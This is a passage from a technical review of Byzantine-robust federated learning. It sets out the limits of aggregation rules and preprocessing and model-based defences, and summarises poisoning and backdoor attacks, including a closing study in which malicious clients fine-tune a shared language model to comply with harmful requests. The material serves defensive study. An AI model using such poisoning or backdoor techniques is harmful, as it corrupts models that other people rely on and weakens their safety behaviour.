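Bulyan's limit is restrictive for a small group. In a consortium of ten hospitals, Bulyan could tolerate one malicious member and Krum could tolerate three. Krum's limit turned out to be less strict than Blanchard and colleagues could prove. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly changed version of Krum that uses more neighbours and works for any f below n/2.

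### What the proofs assume about honest clients

Most of the proofs treat an honest update as the ideal training step plus random noise that averages to zero, and assume that the honest clients' data are IID. Many also assume that each client takes a single step per round, whereas clients in federated averaging usually take several.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum needs the noise to be small. Let g be the ideal step and s the typical distance of an honest update from g. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n and

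η · s < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

The conclusion is that Krum's output points, on average, in broadly the same direction as g, whatever the malicious clients send. For five clients with one malicious, η is about 4.2. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, it is about 36, so the noise must be less than a thirty-sixth of the length of the step for the guarantee to hold. A client can reduce its noise by averaging over more examples. If one example's noise is as large as the step, each client would need about 1,300 examples per update.

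That condition also fails near the end of training, when the ideal step becomes small but the noise doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss (a measure of the model's errors) is nearly flat. Within that region, attackers can use the noise to influence which update Krum chooses. A neural network can also perform badly even where its loss is nearly flat. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* argues that "convergence is not enough", because an attacker can guide training towards such a model.

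Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how much accuracy a server must give up for robustness. Suppose each of n clients holds N examples. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, they proved that the trimmed mean's error is at most of the order

(f/n) / √N + 1 / √(nN)

and that no algorithm can improve on this order. The term 1 / √(nN) is the usual statistical error when nN examples are available, and the other term is the price of malicious clients. The median has an additional error of order 1/N, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and 100 examples each, all three terms are 0.01, ignoring constants. With 25 examples each, the median's additional term rises to 0.04 and the other two only to 0.02. The trimmed mean may therefore suit phones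 with little data better, but its proof needs a stronger assumption, that extreme values are very rare, and the operator must know an upper bound on f.

These rates leave out the number of parameters, which matters a great deal. Yin and colleagues' theorems for the median include the condition

f/n + √(d · log(…) / (n − f)) + (a term for skewness) < 1/2

which can hold only if there are more than about four clients for every parameter. No federated system comes close to that with a neural network. The median can still work well when the condition fails. Yin and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on 40 machines, two of which had wrong labels. Their classifier has about 7,850 parameters, so the theorem would require more than 31,000 machines, yet the median reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the mean and 88.0% for the mean with no attack. Wrong labels are a mild attack,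 however, and the theorem is meant to cover the worst one.

A more basic concern about rules that work one parameter at a time is that small errors add up. An error of the same size in each of d parameters produces an overall error √d times as large, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that the error of the median and trimmed mean can exceed the best possible error by this factor if the proof assumes only that the honest updates have limited variance in every direction.

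The geometric median avoids this problem, and its basic guarantee does not depend on how the data are distributed. If malicious clients hold a share θ of the weight, and θ is below one half, the distance from R to the honest mean is at most

2 · (1 − θ) / (1 − 2θ) · (distance from the honest mean to the farthest honest update)

The multiplier is about 2.7 when 20% of the weight is malicious, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%. Pillutla and colleagues' convergence proof is narrower, covering only least-squares models on IID data, though it allows several local steps per round.

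Cambus and Milentijević (2026) study guarantees of this geometric kind in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*. If R must always be a weighted average of honest updates, the number of malicious clients that a rule can tolerate depends on the number of parameters, and many practical rules don't meet this requirement. They suggest instead using the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. One of their rules keeps R within a ball less than √2 times as wide, and they prove looser bounds for the geometric median and some other common rules. These guarantees require no assumptions about the data or attacks, but they are weak when the honest updates differ widely, because the ball is then large.

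RFA can also run under secure aggregation. The server broadcasts a guess, each client weights its own update by the inverse of the update's distance from the guess, and the server learns only the weighted average, which becomes the next guess. The server therefore doesn't need to compare updates, which secure aggregation would prevent, but clients must compute their weights honestly. Pillutla and colleagues allow a malicious client to send any update but not to lie about its weight, and they note that no method of this type can withstand clients that do. Centred clipping is also a series of averages, and its designers describe it as compatible with secure aggregation. A malicious client could presumably skip the clipping unless some further check prevented it.

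### Why most clients have to be honest

When half the clients are malicious, no aggregation rule can reliably recover the honest mean from the updates alone. Suppose three clients send 1, three send 5, and one of these groups is malicious. The honest mean could be 1 or 5, but the server receives the same six numbers either way, so it cannot tell which group is honest. The attackers could also send 5,000 instead of 5, so the possible error has no limit. The server needs another source of trust, such as the root dataset that FLTrust uses.

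Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give a precise form of this limit. They define a rule's robustness coefficient, κ, as the smallest number for which

‖R − honest mean‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean)

holds for all possible updates and every possible choice of n − f honest clients. A smaller κ means a more accurate rule. They show that κ can be finite only if n > 2f, and that no rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). With 100 clients and 20 malicious, that minimum is 20 / 60, or about 0.33. With 49 malicious it is 24.5, so a rule may technically tolerate 49 attackers and still be of little use.

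The coefficient κ also shows how much Krum loses by keeping a single update. With 100 clients, one of them malicious, the minimum κ for any rule is about 0.01. Bareilles and colleagues' bounds put κ between 0.98 and 5.9 for Krum, and between 0.04 and 1.3 for Multi-Krum with q = n − f. With 20 malicious clients, the ranges are 1.6 to 7.8 for Krum and 1.3 to 4.4 for Multi-Krum. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in every case, but they are consistent with its popularity among practitioners.

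In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof that the repeated version of Multi-Krum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a related guarantee, for any f below n/2, for a version that computes the scores once. Bareilles and colleagues' claim to have the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust is therefore too strong, but their work defines robustness more sharply and tightens the bounds.

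### The limit applies to every round

All these limits apply to the malicious share of clients in a given round, but an operator can at best estimate that share for the whole population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that this mismatch is worse in rounds with fewer clients, because a small random sample is more likely to contain an unusual share of attackers.

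For example, suppose 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients per round. The number of malicious clients will exceed Krum's limit of three in about 12% of rounds and Bulyan's limit of one in about 62%. If the server draws 100 clients instead, the number will almost never exceed Krum's limit of 48, but it will exceed Bulyan's limit of 24 in about 13% of rounds. A rule's proof does not cover rounds that exceed its limit, although *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* points out that such rounds do not necessarily spoil the model.

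In small groups of organisations, such as hospitals, members vary in size, and operators often weight each member's update by how much data it holds. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) observes that the limit then applies to the share of data instead of the number of clients. If one hospital of four holds 55% of the data, a weighted median always returns that hospital's values, so if it is malicious, it controls the model even though the other three are honest. Equal weights would remove this risk but would also give a small clinic's noisy update as much influence as a large hospital's.

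### A small error can still point the wrong way

The median and similar rules keep R near the honest mean, but when that mean is small, R can still have the opposite sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1. The median of all five values is −0.1, an honest client's value only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

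The median is still well within the bound given above for the geometric median, which is the same rule when there is a single parameter. With two of five clients malicious, that bound allows an error of up to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The problem is that the honest values point in different directions. Blanchard and colleagues' noise condition excludes this situation, which is why they can prove that the step goes in the right direction. But the condition also excludes the later part of training, when honest updates usually point in different directions too.

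### Errors that build up over rounds

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that an attacker can exploit the noise in honest updates over many rounds. In each round, the malicious clients push the model in a fixed direction, by too little to stand out from the honest updates. These pushes add up over time, while the honest noise cancels out.

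They proved that this works against any rule that treats each round separately, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median. If a share δ of the clients is malicious and the variance of honest updates is σ², there are strongly convex problems on which the final loss exceeds the optimum by at least a constant times

δσ² / μ

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. In a steep bowl, the honest updates soon push back as hard as the attackers push, so the model settles near the bottom. In a shallow one, it settles much farther away. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the attack continues too.

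Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its own steps instead of the latest one:

new average = β · (old average) + (1 − β) · (latest step)

With momentum set to β = 0.9, the noise falls to about 23% of its original size if the ideal step changes slowly. A steady malicious push stays the same size, so it is easier to notice and the rule can limit it more tightly. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum lets training converge with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, and they designed centred clipping to meet it.

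Momentum requires the same clients to return, and the proof assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no method can converge to the optimum if the set of malicious clients can change every round. Ten hospitals that join every round fit this assumption fairly well, unlike phones that the server samples anew each round.

### When honest clients differ

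If five honest clients send 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2, but the median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end all give 1. The fifth client might be a hospital that treats a disease the others rarely see. Under these three rules it has no influence on the result, and it would have had none if it had sent 600. If this happens every round, the model never learns from the hospital's patients.

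No rule can fix this and still protect against one malicious client. The four clients that agree could be the whole honest group. Their spread would then be zero, so any finite κ requires R to be exactly 1. But if the fifth client is honest and one of the other four is malicious, the honest updates are 1, 1, 1 and 6, with a mean of 2.25. The squared error is then 1.25² ≈ 1.56, and the average squared distance from the mean is about 4.69. Their ratio is 1/3, which equals the minimum f / (n − 2f) for five clients with one malicious.

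Even a rule without this guarantee must be wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of two cases. If all five clients are honest, the right answer is 2, and if the fifth is malicious, it is 1, but the server receives the same numbers in both cases. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same idea to prove a lower bound for a whole training run. It constructs two problems with different best models, on which a robust rule can return identical results in every round. A training method that uses only those results must produce the same model for both problems, and that model is wrong for at least one of them. More rounds or more data per client will not remove the error, because it comes from real differences between clients.

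How large the error is depends on how the clients differ. Researchers often describe the differences with two numbers, G and B:

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over honest clients ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

Here gᵢ is client i's ideal step and g is the average of these steps. G is a constant amount of disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, while B covers disagreement that grows with the size of the step. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) builds its lower bound from two honest clients and a single parameter, x, with the losses

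(μ + δ)x²/2 + εx and (μ − δ)x²/2 − εx

The average of the two clients' losses is μx²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The clients' slopes differ from the average slope by δx + ε in opposite directions, so at x = 0 each still differs from it by ε. A rule that meets the formal definition of robustness may use one client's slope and ignore the other's, which moves the model away from x = 0.

The disagreement also reduces the number of attackers that any method can survive. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the limit

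f/n ≤ 1 / (B² + 2)

This limit is the familiar one half when B is 0, but it falls to a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2. An operator who relies on "less than half" may therefore badly overestimate the protection, and B is hard to measure without trusting the clients.

Aggregation rules can fail even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in another, and so on. Models trained with the median, geometric median or Krum learned to recognise only the two most common of the ten classes. All clients drew from the same distribution, but their updates differed greatly because each reflected the classes that happened to be in its sample. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend caution with these rules for language tasks and unbalanced data, which would include most keyboard apps.

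Attackers can also exploit the differences between honest clients without sending anything unusual. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) describes an attack called mimic, in which malicious clients copy an honest client's update, so no inspection of the updates can distinguish the copies from the original. If five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and two attackers copy the 1, the median falls from 3 to 2.

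*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* also proves that Krum, the median and the geometric median become robust on non-IID data if the server first averages small random groups of updates. *Fixing by Mixing* instead averages each update with its nearest neighbours, which reduces κ to the order of f/n. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as the best possible order. Both steps reduce the error, but they cannot bring it below the lower bounds.

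*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* reduces how much clients must agree on by having them share only the part of the model that extracts features and keep their own final layers. The honest clients' updates to the shared part become more alike as training proceeds, so the error no longer depends on a fixed amount of disagreement. This relies on a set of features that suits every client, which seems plausible for hospitals reading similar scans but less so for clients with unrelated tasks.

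### Convergence and backdoors

Convergence results describe the loss on honest clients' training data, which is not the same as performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) studies how much a trained model can change when one training example changes, since models that change little tend to perform similarly on new data. For one robust rule, when at least a third of clients are malicious, the worst-case change includes a term proportional to

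√(f / (n − 2f))

This is 1 when exactly a third of the clients are malicious and about 5 when 49 of 100 are. In the analysis, clients that send arbitrary updates harm generalisation more than clients that only poison their data, so a rule that looks adequate against wrong labels might generalise worse under model poisoning.

A bound on the honest loss does not rule out backdoors. If no honest client has a picture of a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it, the honest loss is the same whether or not the model reads that sign correctly. Training could converge perfectly, with κ as small as theory allows, and still produce a backdoored model. A robust rule may make a backdoor harder to plant by limiting each malicious update, but the bound does not guarantee this. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they analyse and an open challenge, particularly when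 clients' data differ. Certified defences try to provide a guarantee against backdoors, which has to cover the model's predictions on the attacker's inputs.

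## Preprocessing defences and their designers' experiments

Preprocessing defences try to improve the updates before the aggregation rule combines them, either by cleaning the data that clients train on or by changing the updates once they reach the server. Surveys often group the two kinds together, but only data cleaning depends on the clients' cooperation.

### Cleaning data on the clients

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains many "micro-models" on different subsets of the data and lets them vote on the label of each example. If the poisoned examples sit in only a few subsets, most micro-models are clean and can outvote the false labels. Another method, FedDiv, gives all clients a shared filter for wrong labels, which they train together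 in the same way as the main model. Malicious clients could presumably poison the filter too.

Other methods use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an example and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct ordinary examples well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual example. A picture of a 1 with the label 7 would pass this test, because the picture itself is normal. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) therefore uses the label as well as the picture. Most autoencoders also need clean training data, which a client under attack may not have, but an enhanced version of this detector can learn without it. Raj and colleagues still list extra computation, a need for auxiliary data and sensitivity to settings among the drawbacks of such methods.

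Since the server can't see the data, the clients have to run the preprocessing. A malicious client can skip it, or run it and then send a different update. Li and colleagues cite a study which found that sanitisation works only in cross-silo training with strong authentication, where each organisation cleans its own data. They add that even this assumes the clients are trustworthy.

Cleaning can still help an honest client whose data someone else has tampered with, such as a hospital where an intruder has altered the diagnoses. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to poison the data of many more devices than it can fully control, so this case may be common. They also warn that many sanitisation methods fail against attackers who adapt to them.

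Trusted software or hardware would prevent clients from skipping the preprocessing step. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone's hardware could certify that the phone computed an update correctly from pictures taken by its own camera, although an attacker could still point the camera at something misleading. Google's newest Gboard system does its training on secure hardware, which could in principle also run a cleaning step that phones can't skip.

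*FedNIA* (2025) moves the autoencoder to the server. The server feeds random noise into each client's model, and the autoencoder checks whether the model's internal layers respond as the shared model's do. This doesn't depend on the clients' cooperation, but it rejects suspicious updates rather than cleaning data, which makes it a detection defence.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) places fewer requirements on the clients' data. Honest clients reweight their examples so that they all train towards the same balance of classes. If the target is half healthy and half ill, a clinic with 90 healthy patients and 10 ill ones would count each ill patient nine times as much as a healthy one. Honest updates then differ less, which makes robust aggregation easier. The clients can agree on the balance in advance, or the server can calculate it from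 the class counts they report. Reporting these counts reveals some private information and also lets malicious clients submit false ones.

### Limiting how much data a client can claim

Federated averaging weights clients by their self-reported dataset sizes. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes two ways to exploit this. A client with very little data can claim as much as everyone else, or a client with an ordinary amount can claim far more. If ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them claims 10,000, it gets about 92% of the total weight.

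A cap limits the damage. As *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2021) describes, Portnoy and Hendler proposed in 2020 that the server truncate the reported sizes. With a cap of C examples, client k's weight becomes

min(mₖ, C) / Σⱼ min(mⱼ, C)

With a cap of 200, the lying client's weight falls from 92% to 18%. That is still more than its fair 10%, but a bigger lie would not increase it further.

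A cap also limits the weight of clients that really are large, such as the hospital with 55% of the data in the earlier example. If the four hospitals hold 5,500, 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 records, a cap of 2,000 cuts the largest one's weight to 31%. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) measures attack strength as the larger of the malicious share of clients and the malicious share of data. Without the cap, an attack by the largest hospital alone would exceed one half on that measure.

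*Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) compared aggregation rules on clients with datasets of very unequal size and no attackers. Rules that ignore dataset size, such as Krum and the median, consistently produced less accurate models than rules that use it, because larger datasets produce less noisy updates.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) found drawbacks to both equal weighting and weighting by size. On heart-disease data from several hospitals, with no attack, weighting the ordinary mean by size raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. When one member of a group attacked, weighting by size increased the damage by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points under every robust rule. With the geometric median, for example, the loss of accuracy grew from 6.9 points to 14.5. A cap falls between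 equal weights and full weighting, so an operator must decide how much accuracy to give up for protection against its largest members.

### Clipping updates

Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than a limit M:

clipped Δₖ = Δₖ · min(1, M / ‖Δₖ‖)

In the five-client example, a limit of 1 turns the updates into 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and −1.0. Their mean is 0.58, which is well short of the honest mean of 1.0 but has the right sign. Whatever the malicious client sends, the mean stays between 0.58 and 0.98. In general, f malicious clients can add at most f · M / n to the mean in any direction. Centred clipping measures each update's distance from an earlier estimate instead of from zero.

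*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In every round, the server drew 30 clients, one of which (3.3%) was malicious. To replace the shared model with a backdoored one, a single attacker has to multiply its update by about 30, which makes the update very long. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a length of 3 therefore left nearly all honest ones unchanged, while the attacker could move the model by at most 3 / 30 = 0.1 per round. This limit was enough to mitigate the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was too high to mitigate it.

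The attacker knew the limit and trained its update to stay within it, which made the test harder for the defence. But Sun and colleagues acknowledged that a better attack might exist under the same limit. They also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, which help to undo the backdoor. Avent and colleagues report that other researchers later got past clipping and noise with backdoors on rare inputs. Honest clients seldom have examples of such inputs, so their updates probably do little to correct the model.

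The value of M matters a great deal, but Sun and colleagues didn't say how to choose it. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) sets it to the median length of all the updates received so far. In the example, the median length is 1.0, and the attacker couldn't have raised it much by sending an update longer than −20.

Under secure aggregation, clients would have to clip their own updates and prove cryptographically that they had done so.

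### Adding noise

After clipping and combining the updates, the server can add random noise to every parameter. The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single participant has much effect on the result. Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy would require, because they only wanted to disrupt the backdoor. A clipping limit of 5 had failed by itself, but adding a little noise weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy.

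*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested the same combination on other data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, clipping at 10 cut the attack success rate from 90% to 26%. Clipping at 5 with noise cut it to 16%, but the lower limit may account for part of the further drop. On tweets, with the limit kept at 15, adding noise lowered the success rate from 43% to 35%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered two of them only to 57% and 55%. Clipping seems to account for most of the reduction in these tests, and neither step reliably removes a backdoor from a language model.

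Bagdasaryan and colleagues had been more pessimistic in 2018. In their word-prediction task, clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. With milder settings, the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a single round. The two results may both be right, because the teams used different tasks and honest clients' correct examples worked against the backdoor in the digit test.

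### Bucketing

Clipping handles long updates, but many aggregation rules fail for a different reason, which is that honest updates differ too much. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* adds a step that makes them more alike:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into small groups, or buckets, of s updates each.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
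3. It runs the aggregation rule on the bucket averages.

For example, suppose that 51 honest clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The mean is almost 0, but the median is 1, so half the clients have no influence. If the server pairs the updates at random, about half the pairs contain one of each and average to 0. A quarter average to 1 and a quarter to −1, so the median of the pair averages is almost always 0. In general, averaging updates in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s.

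However, one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, buckets of two give 13 averages, up to five of them contaminated. The malicious share of the inputs thus rises from 20% to as much as 38%. Buckets of three would give nine averages, and five contaminated ones would be a majority. Larger buckets make honest inputs more alike but reduce the number of attackers that the aggregation rule can tolerate. The designers found that buckets of two (s = 2) were usually enough.

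The designers of bucketing tested it with 25 clients, five of them malicious, on handwritten digits divided so that each client had only some of the classes. In the mimic attack, where the malicious clients copy an honest one, bucketing raised accuracy from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the median and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. However, the plain mean reached 93% with no defence. Copying an honest update does little harm to a mean, so in this test bucketing mostly repaired damage that the robust rules had caused. The result for Krum also falls outside the designers' proof, which requires the malicious share after bucketing to stay below a quarter.

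The designers ran four other attacks as well, and bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing depends on a random shuffle, and an unlucky one can spread the attackers across as many buckets as possible. *Fixing by Mixing* removes the randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.

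In the five-client example, f is 1, so each update becomes the average of the four updates closest to it, including itself. For each honest update, those four are the honest ones, so all the honest updates become 1.0. The malicious −20 is averaged with 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 and becomes about −4.3. The trimmed mean then returns 1.0 instead of 0.97. One of its five inputs is still malicious, whereas buckets of two would have made it one of three.

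Mixing does not prevent an honest client's update from being ignored when the client's data are unlike everyone else's. If the updates are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, mixing turns the 6 into 2.25 and leaves the others at 1, so the median is still 1.

If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, mixing beforehand gives a new coefficient of at most

8f / (n − f) · (κ + 1)

For Krum with one malicious client in 100, mixing lowers the upper bound from 5.9 to about 0.56. With 20 malicious clients, the formula gives 17.6, which is worse than the known bound of 7.8 for Krum without mixing. This proof therefore gives little information about mixing when attackers are numerous, but the higher bound doesn't show that mixing does harm.

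The designers tested that case by training a digit classifier on strongly non-IID data with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and running five attacks. The table shows accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage. Without any attack, the model reached 98%.

| Aggregation rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
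| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse, plausibly because up to four of the nine buckets could be contaminated. Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, although under one attack the geometric median did better alone (92%) than with mixing (81%).

The designers of a competing method produced the bucketing results here, and they may have put less effort into tuning bucketing than their own method. Each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that peaked early and then collapsed would look fine in this table. An operator would need good test data to know when to stop training.

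### A clipping limit that adapts

Four of the six designers of nearest-neighbour mixing later co-wrote *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024). It reports that several earlier experiments, including those in *Fixing by Mixing*, had clipped updates at a fixed limit before aggregation, and that the good results had "unknowingly relied" on this clipping. Without it, mixing followed by the trimmed mean or the geometric median fell below 65% accuracy on similarly non-IID digits, with only one malicious client among 11. The same combinations score 79% and 75% in the table, against four malicious clients among 17. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but clipping probably accounts for some of the accuracy credited to mixing.

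If every honest client sends 10 and updates are clipped at a fixed limit of 1, the server receives only 1s, and no aggregation rule can recover the 10. Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping at any fixed limit removes the formal robustness guarantee of the rule that follows. In their tests, a fixed limit worked against clients that reversed their updates but failed completely against clients that trained on wrong labels.

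Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets a new limit every round. The server ranks the updates by length and shortens the longest k of them to the length of the next one, where

k = 2 · (f/n) · (n − f), rounded down

With five clients, one of them malicious, k is 1, so the server shortens the update of −20 to −1.1. The output can then never be longer than the longest honest update, and κ increases by at most 2f / (n − 2f).

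The designers tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with strongly non-IID data and one malicious client among 17, using mixing with every aggregation rule. Under the worst of five attacks, ARC raised accuracy from 16% to 60% for the geometric median and from 14% to 63% for the median, compared with 70% without an attack. Here k is again 1, so ARC shortened one update per round. The most damaging attack must have depended heavily on sending an unusually long update, and ARC might help much less against a subtler attack.

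ARC made little difference when clients' data were more alike and attackers were few. Its advantage also disappeared when training started from badly chosen parameters. With more attackers, ARC also shortens many honest clients' updates. When 20 of 100 clients are malicious, it shortens 32 updates in every round, at least 12 of them from honest clients.

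## Model-based defences and their designers' experiments

Aggregation rules and preprocessing are meant to keep malicious updates from spoiling the shared model. Model-based defences are designed on the assumption that some damage will get through. They limit its effect on each client, repair the model afterwards, or combine many models so that a few malicious clients cannot change a prediction. Some need clean data, a record of every past update or a list of the attackers, which not every operator has.

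### A personal model for each client

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) defines client k's personal model as the v that minimises

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖²

Here Fₖ is the loss on the client's own data and w is the shared model. The second term pulls the personal model towards the shared one, and λ sets how strongly. With λ = 0 the client trains alone, and with a very large λ its personal model is effectively the shared model.

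For example, suppose the model has one parameter and Fₖ(v) = (v − 1)²/2, so the client's own data favour the value 1. If an attacker has moved the shared model w to −3.2, the best personal value, (1 + λw) / (1 + λ), is −1.1 when λ is 1 and 0.62 when λ is 0.1. A small λ therefore protects the client better, but a client with little data then learns less from the others.

In each round, a selected client trains a copy of the shared model and sends its update as usual. It also trains its personal model for a few steps, but never sends it. The server receives only the usual update, so Ditto should work with secure aggregation, but clients must store their personal models between rounds. They could avoid this by waiting for the final shared model and adapting it once, but that worked less well under a strong attack, plausibly because the shared model was already ruined.

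For the simple task of estimating one number per client, Li and colleagues derived the best λ. With n clients, f of them malicious, and N examples each, it is

λ = (σ²/N) · n / (n·τ² + (f / (n − 1)) · (τₐ² − τ²))

where σ² is the noise in one example, τ² is the variance of the honest clients' true values and τₐ² is the variance of the malicious ones. If n and N are 10, σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.1, the best λ is 1 without attackers. Two attackers with a variance of 10 lower it to 0.31.

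Real clients don't know these quantities, so in the experiments each client chose λ using held-out data. The designers assumed that clients could tell whether the attack was strong, and gave them smaller values of λ to choose from when it was. This assumption probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

The table shows average accuracy on honest clients for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

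| Attack | Malicious clients | Shared model | Each client alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| Wrong labels | 50% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Wrong labels | 80% | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| Random parameters | 50% | 70.3% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| Scaled-up updates | 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto remained useful even when most clients had wrong labels, which no aggregation rule can guarantee. But against scaled-up updates, the most damaging attack, honest clients would have done slightly better by ignoring the shared model. Ditto can also be combined with other defences. When 10% of clients sent scaled-up updates, clipping at the server raised Ditto's accuracy from about 70% to 81%.

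Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work. An honest client whose data does not contain the attacker's trigger cannot train its personal model to resist the trigger, so pulling that model towards the shared one might well give it the backdoor too.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning can remove a backdoor that relies on neurons left idle by ordinary inputs. The usual way to find those neurons is to run clean data through the model, which a federated server may not have. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, ask the clients to find them instead:

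1. Each client measures how strongly each neuron in one late layer responds to its own images, and sends the server a ranking.
2. The server averages the rankings and removes neurons, starting with the most idle, until accuracy on a small validation set drops too far.
3. The clients train the pruned model for about ten more rounds to regain accuracy. This step is called fine-tuning.
4. The server sets to zero any weight in that layer that lies unusually far from the layer's average.

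Attackers may strengthen the backdoor again during fine-tuning, so the server adjusts the weights last. The method assumes that most clients are honest, because malicious clients can submit false rankings. If the server has no validation set, the clients can test the pruned model on their own data and report the results.

Pruning alone was unreliable. On handwritten digits, it brought the attack success rate below 10% for only five of 18 backdoors when clients ranked the neurons, and for seven when they voted on which to keep. It removed a backdoor that turned 9s into 1s, but one that turned 9s into 0s still worked every time. Wu and colleagues explain that some backdoors use neurons that the model also needs to classify ordinary images.

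They tested the full method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker trained nine backdoors in separate runs, each triggered by a single changed pixel. Pruning and weight adjustment cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.5 percentage points. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points and the average success rate was 6.4%, although one backdoor still worked 17% of the time.

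The weight adjustment depends on the backdoor having a few extreme weights. On a very small network, it cut the backdoor's average success rate to 3.2% without any pruning. On a larger network, it had no effect by itself, possibly because the backdoor was spread across many spare neurons. An attacker who knew about the defence could presumably spread a backdoor this way on purpose, and modern models have far more spare neurons than the networks tested.

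### Repairing a language model

Several organisations can use federated learning to fine-tune a shared language model on their own examples of requests and answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies malicious clients that train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The shared model then complies with harmful requests more often, but answers ordinary ones about as well as before.

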